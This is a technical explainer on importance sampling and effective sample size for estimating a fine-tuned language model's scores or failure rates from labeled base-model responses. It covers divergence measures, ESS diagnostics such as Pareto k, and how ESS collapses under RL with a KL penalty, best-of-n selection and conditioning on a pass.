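# Effective sample size collapse when reweighting base-model samples toward a fine-tuned language model

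## Reweighting base-model samples to describe a tuned model

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Applied to language models, it estimates how a fine-tuned model behaves by reweighting responses that the model generated before tuning. The estimate is right on average but often useless, because a few responses carry nearly all the weight once tuning has moved the model far from its starting point. Thousands of responses can then have an effective sample size of one or two, meaning that they are no more informative than one or two equally weighted responses would be.

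In a common case, a developer has a few thousand responses from a language model, each labeled by people with either a quality score or a yes or no for some kind of failure. The developer then fine-tunes the model and wants the new average score or failure rate without paying for new labels. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts from this situation, in which human labels for earlier models lag behind the newer models that people want to evaluate. Classical off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one model performs from data that another model generated, assumes that nobody can run the new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that language models are different, because generating text is cheap and grading it is expensive. Reweighting is therefore meant to reuse the existing labels by counting each old response more or less heavily, according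 to how much more or less likely the tuned model is to produce it.

Here the base model, π0, is the model that generated the labeled responses, even if it had already been tuned. The tuned model is π.

### The identity

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) is the product of these:

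π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(end | x, y₁, …, y_T)

The last factor is the probability of stopping at the end of y. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) write it out separately in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. Without it, the product is the probability that a response begins with y, which is larger. Generation also has to stop eventually, and a maximum response length ensures this, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. They also explain that the calculation is fast because a single forward pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response, whereas a model must generate tokens one after another.

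Now let f(x, y) be the label that a person would give to response y. For a given prompt, the developer wants the tuned model's average label, a sum over all possible responses:

V(π) = Σ π(y | x) · f(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by the base model's probability changes nothing:

V(π) = Σ π0(y | x) · (π(y | x) / π0(y | x)) · f(x, y)

The sum is now an average over base-model responses. Writing E₀ for that average and w for the quotient in parentheses,

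V(π) = E₀[w · f]

This is the importance sampling identity, and *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same steps. The quotient w is the importance weight of the response. To use the identity, the developer takes n labeled responses from the base model, multiplies each label by the response's weight, adds up the results, and divides by n. With many prompts, the developer also averages over prompts, which have to come from the mix the developer cares about.

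The weight is a product over tokens because both probabilities are. Each factor is a token ratio, which is the tuned model's probability of a token, given the text before it, divided by the base model's probability of the same token. In practice, software sums the differences in log-probability and exponentiates the total, because the probability of a long response can be too small to store accurately.

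If f equals 1 for every response, the identity becomes E₀[w] = 1, so the weights average one whatever the two models are.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and only C is a failure.

| Response | Base probability | Tuned probability | Weight | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | no |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 | no |
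| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | yes |

Tuning has raised the failure rate from 1% to 40%. The identity gives the new rate exactly, because only C contributes and 0.01 × 40 × 1 = 0.40.

Suppose the developer draws twenty responses from the base model. With probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, none of them is C, and the estimated failure rate is zero. The standard error computed from those twenty responses is also zero, so the developer cannot tell from the output that the estimate is wrong. About 17% of the time, C appears once and the estimate is 40/20 = 2, a failure rate of 200%. In the remaining 2% or so of cases, the estimate is 4 or more. Over repeated samples the estimates average 0.40, as the identity implies, but no single sample of twenty can give an estimate near 0.40.

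The estimate improves slowly with more data. With a hundred responses, the chance of missing C is still 37%. With a thousand, the standard error is about 0.13, compared with 0.015 for direct sampling, which requires drawing and labeling a thousand new responses from the tuned model. This example is mild, and Han and Hu warn that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agentic traces.

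### What the identity assumes

The derivation divides by π0(y | x), so the base model has to give some probability to every response that the tuned model can produce, a condition called shared support. Language models satisfy it in theory because they compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, as Vieira and colleagues note. Common sampling settings can violate it. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach a threshold p, and all other tokens then have zero probability of appearing, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains. If each response in the example were a single token, a threshold of 0.95 would remove C, and the estimated failure rate would be zero no matter how many responses were sampled.

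*Stale but Stable* describes two remedies for people who are training a model. They can apply the sampler's list of allowed tokens to the model in training as well, or turn truncation off when generating. Neither is much help to a developer who already has an archive of labels. It is too late to regenerate the archive, and applying the old list to the tuned model would give results for a different model, one that can only use tokens the base model's sampler allowed.

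Both probabilities also have to be exact. The software that generates responses quickly and the software that trains models do the arithmetic differently, so they can compute different probabilities for the same token even with identical model parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability is small but that the largest can reach 1.0, with one program giving the token a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. One such token makes the weight of the whole response unusable.

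Landesberg and Narayan provide the best evidence on how much this matters for evaluation. They compared the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B with a clone that differed only in its random seed, on 4,961 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Every weight should have been one, and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the sample. It was 26%, even though no tuning separated the two models. Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokenization, nondeterminism in the service that computed the probabilities, and rounding.

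Many developers cannot get the probabilities needed for reweighting. At the end of 2025, Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer scoring of supplied text for their chat models, and that among companies hosting open-weight models, only Fireworks AI did so reliably. Anyone who has the weights of both models can score the text themselves.

Both models must also score the same sequence of tokens, and the same text can be encoded as different tokens. Vieira and colleagues show that the string "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible token encodings and that a model can generate any of them, though the standard one is the most likely. If an archive stores only text, the developer has to encode it again, which may produce different tokens. Storing the token IDs avoids this. The two models must share a vocabulary too, or token ratios have no meaning.

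Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list retokenization among several such faults in training systems, and two of the others apply directly to archives of labels. One is that some engines report token probabilities that differ from the ones they sampled with, for instance because of top-p. The denominator of the weight has to come from the distribution that produced the token, including temperature and truncation, and the numerator has to describe the tuned model under the settings its users will get. The other fault is selection. If people labeled only the responses that a filter had flagged, the archive is no longer a sample from the base model, and the weights do not correct for that.

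The mean of the weights can serve as a check because its expected value is one, even when the two models differ. *Advantage Matching* (2026) plots this mean during a training run, finds that it departs from one, and interprets the departure as a sign of mismatch between the sampling model and the model in training. That interpretation needs some care, because inexact probabilities, missing support and chance can all move the observed mean, and the mean alone doesn't show which of these is responsible. In the three-response example, the weights average about 0.6 when top-p has removed C, and also about 0.6 in a typical small sample where C was possible but did not turn up.

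### KL and chi-square divergence

Two numbers summarize how far the tuned model has moved. The KL divergence is the average log weight under the tuned model:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y | x) · log w

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weights under the base model:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E₀[w²] − 1

In the example, the KL divergence is 1.51 nats and the chi-square divergence is 16.1. Nearly all of the chi-square divergence comes from C, because squaring its weight of 40 gives 1,600. KL uses the logarithm of the weight, so a single extreme response affects it much less.

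Neither KL nor chi-square is symmetric. With the models exchanged, so that tuned-model samples describe the base model, KL falls to 0.84 nats and chi-square to 1.7. The asymmetry reflects a real difference in difficulty. If a tuned model never produces outputs that hold half of the base model's probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, every weight is 0 or 2 and KL(π ‖ π0) is only 0.69 nats. Reweighting works well in this case, and the only loss is that half the labels are wasted. Yet KL(π0 ‖ π) is infinite for the same pair. KL(π ‖ π0) is the more relevant direction because reweighting is harmed by behavior that tuning adds, while behavior that tuning removes does little harm.

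The main theorem on sample size uses the same direction of KL divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL(π ‖ π0)) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log weight stays close to its average under the tuned model. With far fewer samples, the observed mean weight is usually too low. The condition fails in the three-response example, where the log weight has a standard deviation of 2 nats. The theorem allows an error of that order in the exponent, and the formula's estimate of exp(1.51), or about 4.5 samples, is far too low.

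### Other uses of the same weights

Much of the recent work on these weights is about training. In reinforcement learning, one set of machines often generates responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another set updates the current version, and the weights correct the gradient for the difference. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the core difficulty in that setting as variance in finite samples, not bias, and the same is true of evaluation. But a trainer can refresh the outdated copy when the two models differ too much, while a developer with an archive of labeled base-model samples has to correct for all the change made by fine-tuning and can't reduce it.

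Trainers also often replace the weight of the whole response with separate token ratios, which vary much less. Han and Hu show that this gives an unbiased estimate of a different quantity. Token ratios correct the choice of each token but leave the text before it distributed as the sampling model would produce it. That can be good enough for a small training step, but it is the wrong quantity for evaluation. If the tuned model fails mainly after an opening that the base model rarely uses, token ratios leave that opening as rare as it was in the base model's samples. A method's success with token ratios is therefore weak evidence that it can estimate a tuned model's failure rate.

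The weights can also be used to estimate rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a model shows some behavior once in a million responses, plain sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. The analyst can instead choose a distribution in which the behavior is more common, sample from it, and reweight the results to match the original model. An archive of base-model responses doesn't allow that choice. If tuning has introduced a new failure, the base model is a poor distribution to sample from because the failure is rare in its responses.

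Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a single event to within a small relative error. The required sample size is again an exponential of a KL divergence, this time between the target model restricted to the event and the sampling model. For response C, estimating the tuned model's 40% failure rate takes on the order of 100 base-model responses, while estimating the base model's 1% failure rate takes on the order of 2.5 tuned-model responses. With twenty tuned-model responses, the standard error of the 1% estimate is below 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for twenty base-model responses.

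## What effective sample size measures

Effective sample size (ESS) measures how unequal a set of weights is, on a scale that reads as a number of samples. For n responses with weights w₁, …, wₙ,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Equal weights give an ESS of n. If one weight is much larger than the sum of the others, the ESS is close to 1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ESS, so many authors first divide each weight by the total. With these normalized weights, w̄ᵢ, the formula becomes 1/Σ w̄ᵢ².

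Survey statisticians used the formula first. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* applied it to surveys in which some respondents count for more than others. The reasoning is short, and Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a version of it. Treat the weights as fixed numbers and the outcomes as independent draws with the same variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)² = σ² / ESS

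which is the variance of a plain average of ESS outcomes.

The assumption that weights and outcomes are unrelated fails in importance sampling, because both depend on the response. In the three-response example, the response with by far the largest weight is also the only failure. A 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong started from a definition that allows weights and outcomes to be related.

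### Kong's ratio of variances

Kong compared the weighted sample with direct sampling from the target, which here is the tuned model. With n responses in each case,

ESS = n · Var(direct average) / Var(weighted average)

The weighted average is self-normalized, Σ wf / Σ w. If its variance is ten times that of direct sampling, a thousand base-model responses give as precise an estimate as a hundred tuned-model responses. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstruct the steps from this definition to the formula in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. The derivation below is slightly more compact. In it, V is the tuned model's true average label and E_π is an average over its responses.

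For large n, the variance of the weighted average is approximately

(1/n) · E₀[w²(f − V)²] = (1/n) · E_π[w(f − V)²]

The two sides are equal by the importance sampling identity. Direct sampling has variance (1/n) · E_π[(f − V)²]. The expectation on the right-hand side splits into two terms:

E_π[w(f − V)²] = E_π[w] · E_π[(f − V)²] + Cov_π(w, (f − V)²)

Kong's approximation drops the covariance. The variance of the labels then cancels from the ratio, which leaves n / E_π[w]. Since E_π[w] = E₀[w²], and the mean squared weight is one plus the chi-square divergence,

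ESS / n ≈ 1 / E₀[w²] = 1 / (1 + χ²)

Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives the usual formula. Elvira and colleagues found this last step only in a 2010 blog post by Robert, not in any published article.

The covariance is positive when the responses with large weights also have labels far from the average. Kong, Liu and Wong admitted in 1994 that the covariance isn't guaranteed to be small, but they liked that their result didn't involve the outcome.

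In the three-response example, the mean squared weight is 17.1. The ESS fraction is 1/17.1, or about 5.8%, so a thousand base-model responses are equivalent to about 58 from the tuned model. Keeping the covariance lowers the fraction to 4.0% for the failure rate, because C has both the largest weight and the label farthest from the average of 0.40.

Suppose people instead gave A a quality score of 0, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.5. The tuned model's average score is 0.5, which is exactly C's score, so C's large weight adds very little error to the estimate. The ESS fraction for this average is 55%, but the formula still gives 5.8% because the weights haven't changed. A developer looking for failures that tuning introduced will usually have a lower ESS than this, because those failures are the responses with large weights.

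Effective sample size also depends on the estimator. Dividing by n instead of by the sum of the weights gives an ESS fraction of only 1.5% for the failure rate. Elvira and colleagues criticize the approximation for giving the same answer for both estimators.

A developer who has labels can estimate an ESS for a particular outcome. The squared standard error of the self-normalized estimate V̂ is approximately Σ w̄ᵢ²(fᵢ − V̂)². *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) recommends using this approximation when the weights are well enough behaved. The outcome's ESS is the weighted variance of the labels divided by this squared standard error. If the sample contains no failures, both quantities are zero and the ESS is undefined. Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021) also start from the dependence of the required sample size on the quantity of interest, and they propose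 a rule for when to stop sampling.

### The ESS of a sample and its large-sample value

The 5.8% is a property of the two models. A developer who computes ESS from a finite set of weights gets only an estimate of it, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

In the same example, a typical draw of twenty base-model responses has 18 As and 2 Bs, which gives an ESS of 6.6, or 33% of the sample. Replacing one A with a C lowers the ESS to 1.7. About 12% of the time, all twenty responses are A and the ESS is at its maximum of 20. A high ESS may therefore mean only that the sample has missed the responses with the largest weights.

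The ESS of a sample can't fall below 1, however far apart the models are. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains why by showing that the chi-square divergence between n normalized weights and n equal weights is at most n − 1. If the true ESS fraction is one in a million, a thousand responses are equivalent to a thousandth of a direct sample, but the formula still gives at least 1. An ESS of 1 or 2 therefore puts almost no upper limit on the mismatch between the models.

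Part of this problem is avoidable with language models, because computing a weight takes two probabilities and no label. A developer with access to both models can compute weights for as many new, unlabeled responses as the budget allows. These responses can also come from the tuned model. Because E_π[w] = E₀[w²], the average weight of tuned-model responses estimates the mean squared weight under the base model. In the example, twenty tuned-model responses would give an estimate of about 17, with a standard error of about 4. The estimate becomes less reliable as the models move apart, because the average then also includes rare, very large weights.

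### Tokens, responses and Markov chains

The formula works on any list of positive numbers, including token ratios, but an ESS over tokens describes only the partial correction that token ratios make. If token ratios were independent with a mean square of 1.01, the ESS fraction would be 99% over tokens but 0.7% over whole responses of 500 tokens. An ESS over tokens also counts far more items than there are labels, since a thousand responses may contain half a million tokens but have only a thousand human judgments.

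Statisticians also use "effective sample size" for Markov chain Monte Carlo, where each draw depends on the one before. The draws have equal weight, but the effective sample size is smaller than the number of draws, n, because nearby draws are similar. The usual formula is n / (1 + 2Σρₜ), where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. Independently sampled responses have no such correlation, though a developer learns less about prompts in general from several responses to one prompt than from the same number spread over many prompts.

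A good value for this second kind of ESS doesn't indicate whether any weights are extreme. In *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, Vehtari simulated four chains of 1,000 draws and transformed them to have increasingly heavy tails, up to a distribution with no finite mean. The standard Markov chain diagnostics looked good throughout. When weighted draws come from a Markov chain, both losses apply. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) multiply the importance sampling ESS by the chain's relative efficiency in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper.

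### Published objections to the formula

Elvira and colleagues conclude that the derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. Some of their objections matter less for language models. The derivation assumes that the weights average one, which is false for many problems in Bayesian statistics but true here. They also consider the formula's inability to reveal infinite variance a major defect. If the models share support and responses have a maximum length, the number of possible responses is finite and so is the variance, although it may be so large that this makes no practical difference.

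A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. In one test, Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution using samples from another normal distribution, whose mean was shifted by up to three standard deviations. The formula overstated the true ESS at every shift, and the error grew with the shift. In large samples, a shift of μ standard deviations makes the formula too high by a factor of 1 + μ², which is fivefold at two standard deviations. When the two means were equal and the sampling distribution was wider, the true ESS was sometimes above n, which the formula can never exceed, because the extra samples in the tails helped estimate the mean. Elvira and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the common belief that a low ESS always means failure.

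The formula also doesn't account for the content of the samples. Some methods resample, drawing a new set from the weighted one with probabilities proportional to the weights. The new samples all have equal weight, so the ESS returns to n even if they are n copies of one response. A developer who resamples an archive should therefore report the ESS from before resampling.

Another assumption is that every sample comes independently from the same distribution. An archive that pools responses from several earlier models violates this assumption. Elvira and colleagues show that the formula can then underestimate the ESS. In one of their examples, which drew equal numbers of samples from three distributions, the true ESS was about seven times what the formula gave.

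Their rare-event example is an objection to the definition of ESS, not to the approximation. If the base and tuned models are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS is exactly n. But a sample of 4,000 responses would still have a 96% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. ESS compares reweighting only with direct sampling, which would miss the failure just as often.

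### Estimated variance as a test of convergence

A natural alternative is to estimate the variance of the result and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this test is fundamentally flawed. For the estimate that divides by n, the usual formula is

v = (1/n²) Σ wᵢ²fᵢ² − V̂²/n

where V̂ is now that estimate. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending on ε alone, at which v falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every pair of distributions and every outcome whose mean square under the target is at most one. The sample size that reweighting really needs depends on the distributions and can be arbitrarily large, so for some pairs the test will almost certainly pass too early.

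The theorem has little direct practical use, because its upper limit on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a numerical example, which is more persuasive. It amounts to two models that write 100 independent tokens, each a 0 or a 1, where the base model picks 1 half the time and the tuned model picks it 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the average weight, which is known to be 1. They found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, and that this was falsely reassuring when compared with the actual error. The true mean squared weight is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, so the true standard error with a thousand responses is about 53. The estimate is too low because the responses that account for this error almost never appear in the sample.

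ESS uses the same squared weights, so it may be unreliable for the same reason. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not prove this for self-normalized diagnostics, but they expect problems with any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate, including an estimated KL divergence.

They propose looking at the largest normalized weight instead:

Q = max wᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Their criterion is the expected value of Q at a given sample size, and they suggest a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, the most heavily weighted response carries at most about 1% of the total weight on average. Any sample with Q at or below 0.01 has an ESS of at least 100, because the ESS is never smaller than 1/Q.

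One archive gives one value of Q, and Q varies a lot between samples. In the example above, Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged Q over 500 simulations at each sample size. The average was very stable and showed the lack of convergence in small samples. A developer can likewise average Q over repeated sets of fresh, unlabeled responses from the base model.

A small expected Q is necessary for convergence but doesn't guarantee it, as their counterexample shows. Suppose the base model chooses uniformly among N responses, and the tuned model puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until the favored response appears, every weight in the sample is exactly 1/2, so both Q and the ESS look ideal. But the average weight is also 1/2, although its expected value is 1. A developer who can compute exact probabilities would notice this discrepancy, but it can't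 be detected when the weights are known only up to a constant.

### Entropy-based ESS

Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, treat ESS as a measure of distance between the normalized weights and equal weights, and compare several alternatives. One uses entropy:

ESS_H = exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ)

Sanz-Alonso recommends ESS_H when the mean squared weight is infinite. As the sample grows, ESS_H / n approaches exp(−KL(π ‖ π0)), just as the ordinary ESS fraction approaches 1/(1 + χ²). Large weights affect ESS_H less than the ordinary ESS, so ESS_H is always at least as high. In the three-response example, the measures compare as follows.

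| Measure | 18 A, 2 B | 17 A, 2 B, 1 C | Large-sample fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / largest normalized weight | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
| ESS | 6.6 | 1.7 | 5.8% |
| Entropy-based ESS | 11.3 | 3.0 | 22% |

All three are too optimistic when C is missing. Martino and colleagues also compared such measures with the true ESS in simulations with normal distributions. With a thousand samples and a shifted center, the true ESS always lay between the ordinary ESS and the inverse of the largest weight, and it was closer to the inverse of the largest weight when the shift was large. This is some reason to look at that lower number when the models are far apart.

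The best-known threshold for ESS is n/2. It comes from particle filters, algorithms that track a changing quantity with a weighted sample and resample when ESS falls below the threshold. Martino and colleagues point out that n/2 is also about the average ESS of a set of weights chosen uniformly at random. For the entropy-based version of ESS, that average is about 0.66n, and there is no comparable standard threshold. Neither number measures how accurate an estimate is. An ESS of 2,000 from 10,000 samples is below n/2 but may be ample for estimating an average score.

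### The Hill index and Pareto k

Two further diagnostics use the largest weights to judge how heavy the tail is, meaning how slowly the probability of a large weight falls as the weight grows. If the chance that a weight exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−1/γ), then γ is the tail index. The variance is finite when γ is below 1/2, and the mean is finite when γ is below 1. Sort the weights from largest to smallest as w₍₁₎ ≥ w₍₂₎ ≥ …, and choose how many of them, m, to treat as the tail. Hill's estimator from 1975 is

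γ̂ = (1/m) Σ log(w₍ᵢ₎ / w₍ₘ₊₁₎), with the sum over i = 1, …, m

The Hill estimate of the weights' tail index is the average amount, in nats, by which the top m log weights exceed the next largest. If the top 50 exceed the 51st by 0.8 nats on average, the estimate is 0.8, well above the limit of 1/2 for a finite variance.

The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the choice of m. Raising m by one can move the estimate substantially away from the true value (*Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index*, 2025), and the estimator can be significantly biased for some choices of m (*On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data*, 2014).

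Pareto k, the diagnostic of Vehtari and colleagues, estimates the same kind of index with a fixed rule for the size of the tail. It takes the largest 20% of the weights or the largest 3√n, whichever is fewer, so 189 weights out of 4,000. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them, with density

(1/σ) · (1 + k(w − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1) for w > u

The tail begins at the cutoff u, σ sets its scale, and k sets its shape. As with γ, the variance is infinite when k is 1/2 or more, and the mean is infinite when k is 1 or more.

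Vehtari and colleagues set the upper limit on k for a reliable estimate at 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) or 0.7, whichever is lower. The limit is 0.5 for 100 responses, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 above about 2,000. Solving for n gives a minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 responses at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. They describe the 10 as an ad hoc choice that fitted their experiments. The limits assume that the analyst smooths the largest weights with the fitted distribution. In the 2017 version, they found ESS highly unreliable for unmodified weights once the estimated k passed 1/2.

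True weights always have a finite mean, and a language model's weights also have an upper bound, so an estimated k above 1 can't be correct. Vehtari and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because a bound far above every weight in the sample doesn't affect how the reweighted estimate behaves. They showed this with 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, reweighted to a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights that mattered. The weights were bounded in every case, but at 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight they observed. The estimated k rose with the number of dimensions and eventually passed 1.

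Pareto k also fails on Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, although their general objection doesn't apply to it because it is not an importance sampling estimate. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this case but report that they have never seen such behavior in their own simulations and applications, except in very small samples. Much of that experience comes from Bayesian statistics, where the two distributions usually differ smoothly. Fine-tuning can teach a model one specific new response, which is much closer to the counterexample.

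## How the effective sample size falls as optimization strengthens

Fine-tuning usually optimizes a measure such as a reward model's score or the pass rate on a set of tests. The ESS fraction falls as the optimization gets stronger, and simple algebra gives the exact rate for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, choosing the best of n responses, and keeping only responses that pass a check. The form of the tuned model in each case and the KL formula for best-of-n come from published work. The other KL formulas and all the ESS fractions follow from the definitions, as shown below.

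### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers often train a model to maximize its average reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

A smaller β means stronger optimization. For a given prompt, the best possible tuned model is

π(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(r/β)]

This form is called exponential tilting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it as an idealized version of reinforcement learning. The weight is w = exp(r/β)/Z, so it depends on a response only through its reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the KL divergence is the average of r/β under the tuned model, minus log Z.

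Suppose the rewards of base-model responses to the prompt have a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = σ²/(2β²), and the tuned model's rewards are also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and a mean of σ²/β. It follows that

KL = σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²)

E₀[w²] = E₀[exp(2r/β)] / Z² = exp(2σ²/β² − σ²/β²) = exp(σ²/β²)

ESS fraction = exp(−σ²/β²) = exp(−2 KL)

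Halving β quadruples the KL divergence. With σ = 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 2 nats at β = 0.5, and 8 nats at β = 0.25. The ESS fraction falls from 37% to 1.8% to about one in nine million.

The average reward rises by σ²/β, which equals σ√(2 KL). Aouad and colleagues prove that with Gaussian rewards, no tuned model can gain more than this for a given KL divergence. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the ESS fraction from rewards alone. If tuning raised the average reward by g within-prompt standard deviations, the KL divergence is at least g²/2 nats. For the tilted model, the ESS fraction is exp(−g²), which is 1.8% for a gain of two standard deviations and 0.012% for three.

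Real rewards are not exactly Gaussian. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They examined the score distributions for four prompts, and all four had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. For mild tilting, a skewness of s changes the coefficient 2 in exp(−2 KL) to about 2 + (2/3) · s · σ/β. With s = −0.5 and σ/β = 1, the coefficient is about 1.7, so the collapse is somewhat slower than in the Gaussian case.

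### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection changes a model's behavior without changing its parameters. The developer draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let u be the fraction of base-model responses with a lower reward than a given response. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model, and the highest of n such values has density n·u^(n−1). That density is the weight. The average of log u under the tuned model is −1/n, so

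KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

E₀[w²] = ∫ n² u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1)

ESS fraction = (2n − 1)/n²

For large n, the ESS fraction of best-of-n is about 2/n, so doubling n halves it. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats and an ESS fraction of 3.1%, so a thousand labeled responses have an effective sample size of about 31.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same result differently, by bounding a family of divergences for best-of-n. The divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the mean squared weight, is at most log(n²/(2n − 1)).

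The result is only a bound because real responses can have ties or large individual probabilities. Many papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. If the reward is pass or fail, the base model passes 10% of the time, and selection breaks ties at random, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 2.29 nats instead of 3.17, and an ESS fraction of 10% instead of 3.1%. The formula is much more accurate for long responses with finely graded rewards, because two of them are rarely identical or tied.

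### Conditioning on a pass

Suppose the tuned model behaves exactly like the base model except that it never fails some check, which the base model passes with probability p. Every passing response has weight 1/p and every failing response has weight 0. Therefore

KL = log(1/p)

E₀[w²] = p · (1/p²) = 1/p

ESS fraction = p

In this case the ESS is the number of labeled responses that pass. The developer can throw away the failures and average the rest.

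This case is relevant to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way. Without the penalty there is no β, so the formula for KL-penalized training does not apply. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that among all models that always pass, the base model conditioned on passing has the smallest KL divergence from the base. They also prove that policy gradient, a standard training method, converges to the closest always-passing model it can represent. The second proof assumes that any mixture of two representable models is also representable, which is not true of neural networks, so it is better evidence of a tendency than of where a particular training run will end.

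Conditioning also gives the highest possible ESS fraction for a model that always passes. More generally, if the base model passes with probability p and the tuned model with probability q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E₀[w²] ≥ q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)

This bound requires only two rates and no token probabilities. It works for any behavior, including failures, that can be detected by a classifier that takes little compute. In the three-response example, the failure rate rises from 1% to 40%, and the bound gives an ESS fraction of at most 6.1%. The true value is 5.8%, so this one change accounts for almost all of the loss.

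With many prompts, the hardest ones affect the ESS most. If the base model passes half the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, its overall pass rate is about 25%. But the mean squared weight is the average of 2 and 100, or 51, so the ESS fraction is about 2%.

### The three laws compared

| Tuning | Weight | KL | Standard deviation of log w under the tuned model | ESS fraction | ESS fraction at 3.17 nats |
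| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL-penalized, Gaussian rewards | exp(r/β)/Z | σ²/(2β²) | √(2 KL) | exp(−2 KL) | 0.17% |
| Best-of-n | n·u^(n−1) | log n − (n − 1)/n | (n − 1)/n | (2n − 1)/n² | 3.1% |
| Conditioning on a pass | 1/p or 0 | log(1/p) | 0 | p | 4.2% |

At the same KL divergence as best-of-64, the Gaussian tilt has an ESS fraction about 18 times lower. If rewards are Gaussian, the tilt raises the average reward only slightly more, by 2.5 standard deviations compared with about 2.3 for best-of-64.

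Best-of-64 and the Gaussian tilt have different ESS fractions because their log weights spread differently. The weights of best-of-64 never exceed 64, while those of the Gaussian tilt have no upper limit, so a few responses with extremely high rewards dominate its mean squared weight. This difference comes more from the shape of the reward distribution than from the method. If the reward is uniform between two limits, strong tilting gives an ESS fraction of about (2/e) · exp(−KL), just as best-of-n does for large n.

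### What KL says about the ESS fraction

The ESS fraction can never exceed exp(−KL). The proof takes one line. Since E₀[w²] = E_π[w], and the logarithm is a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

log E₀[w²] = log E_π[w] ≥ E_π[log w] = KL

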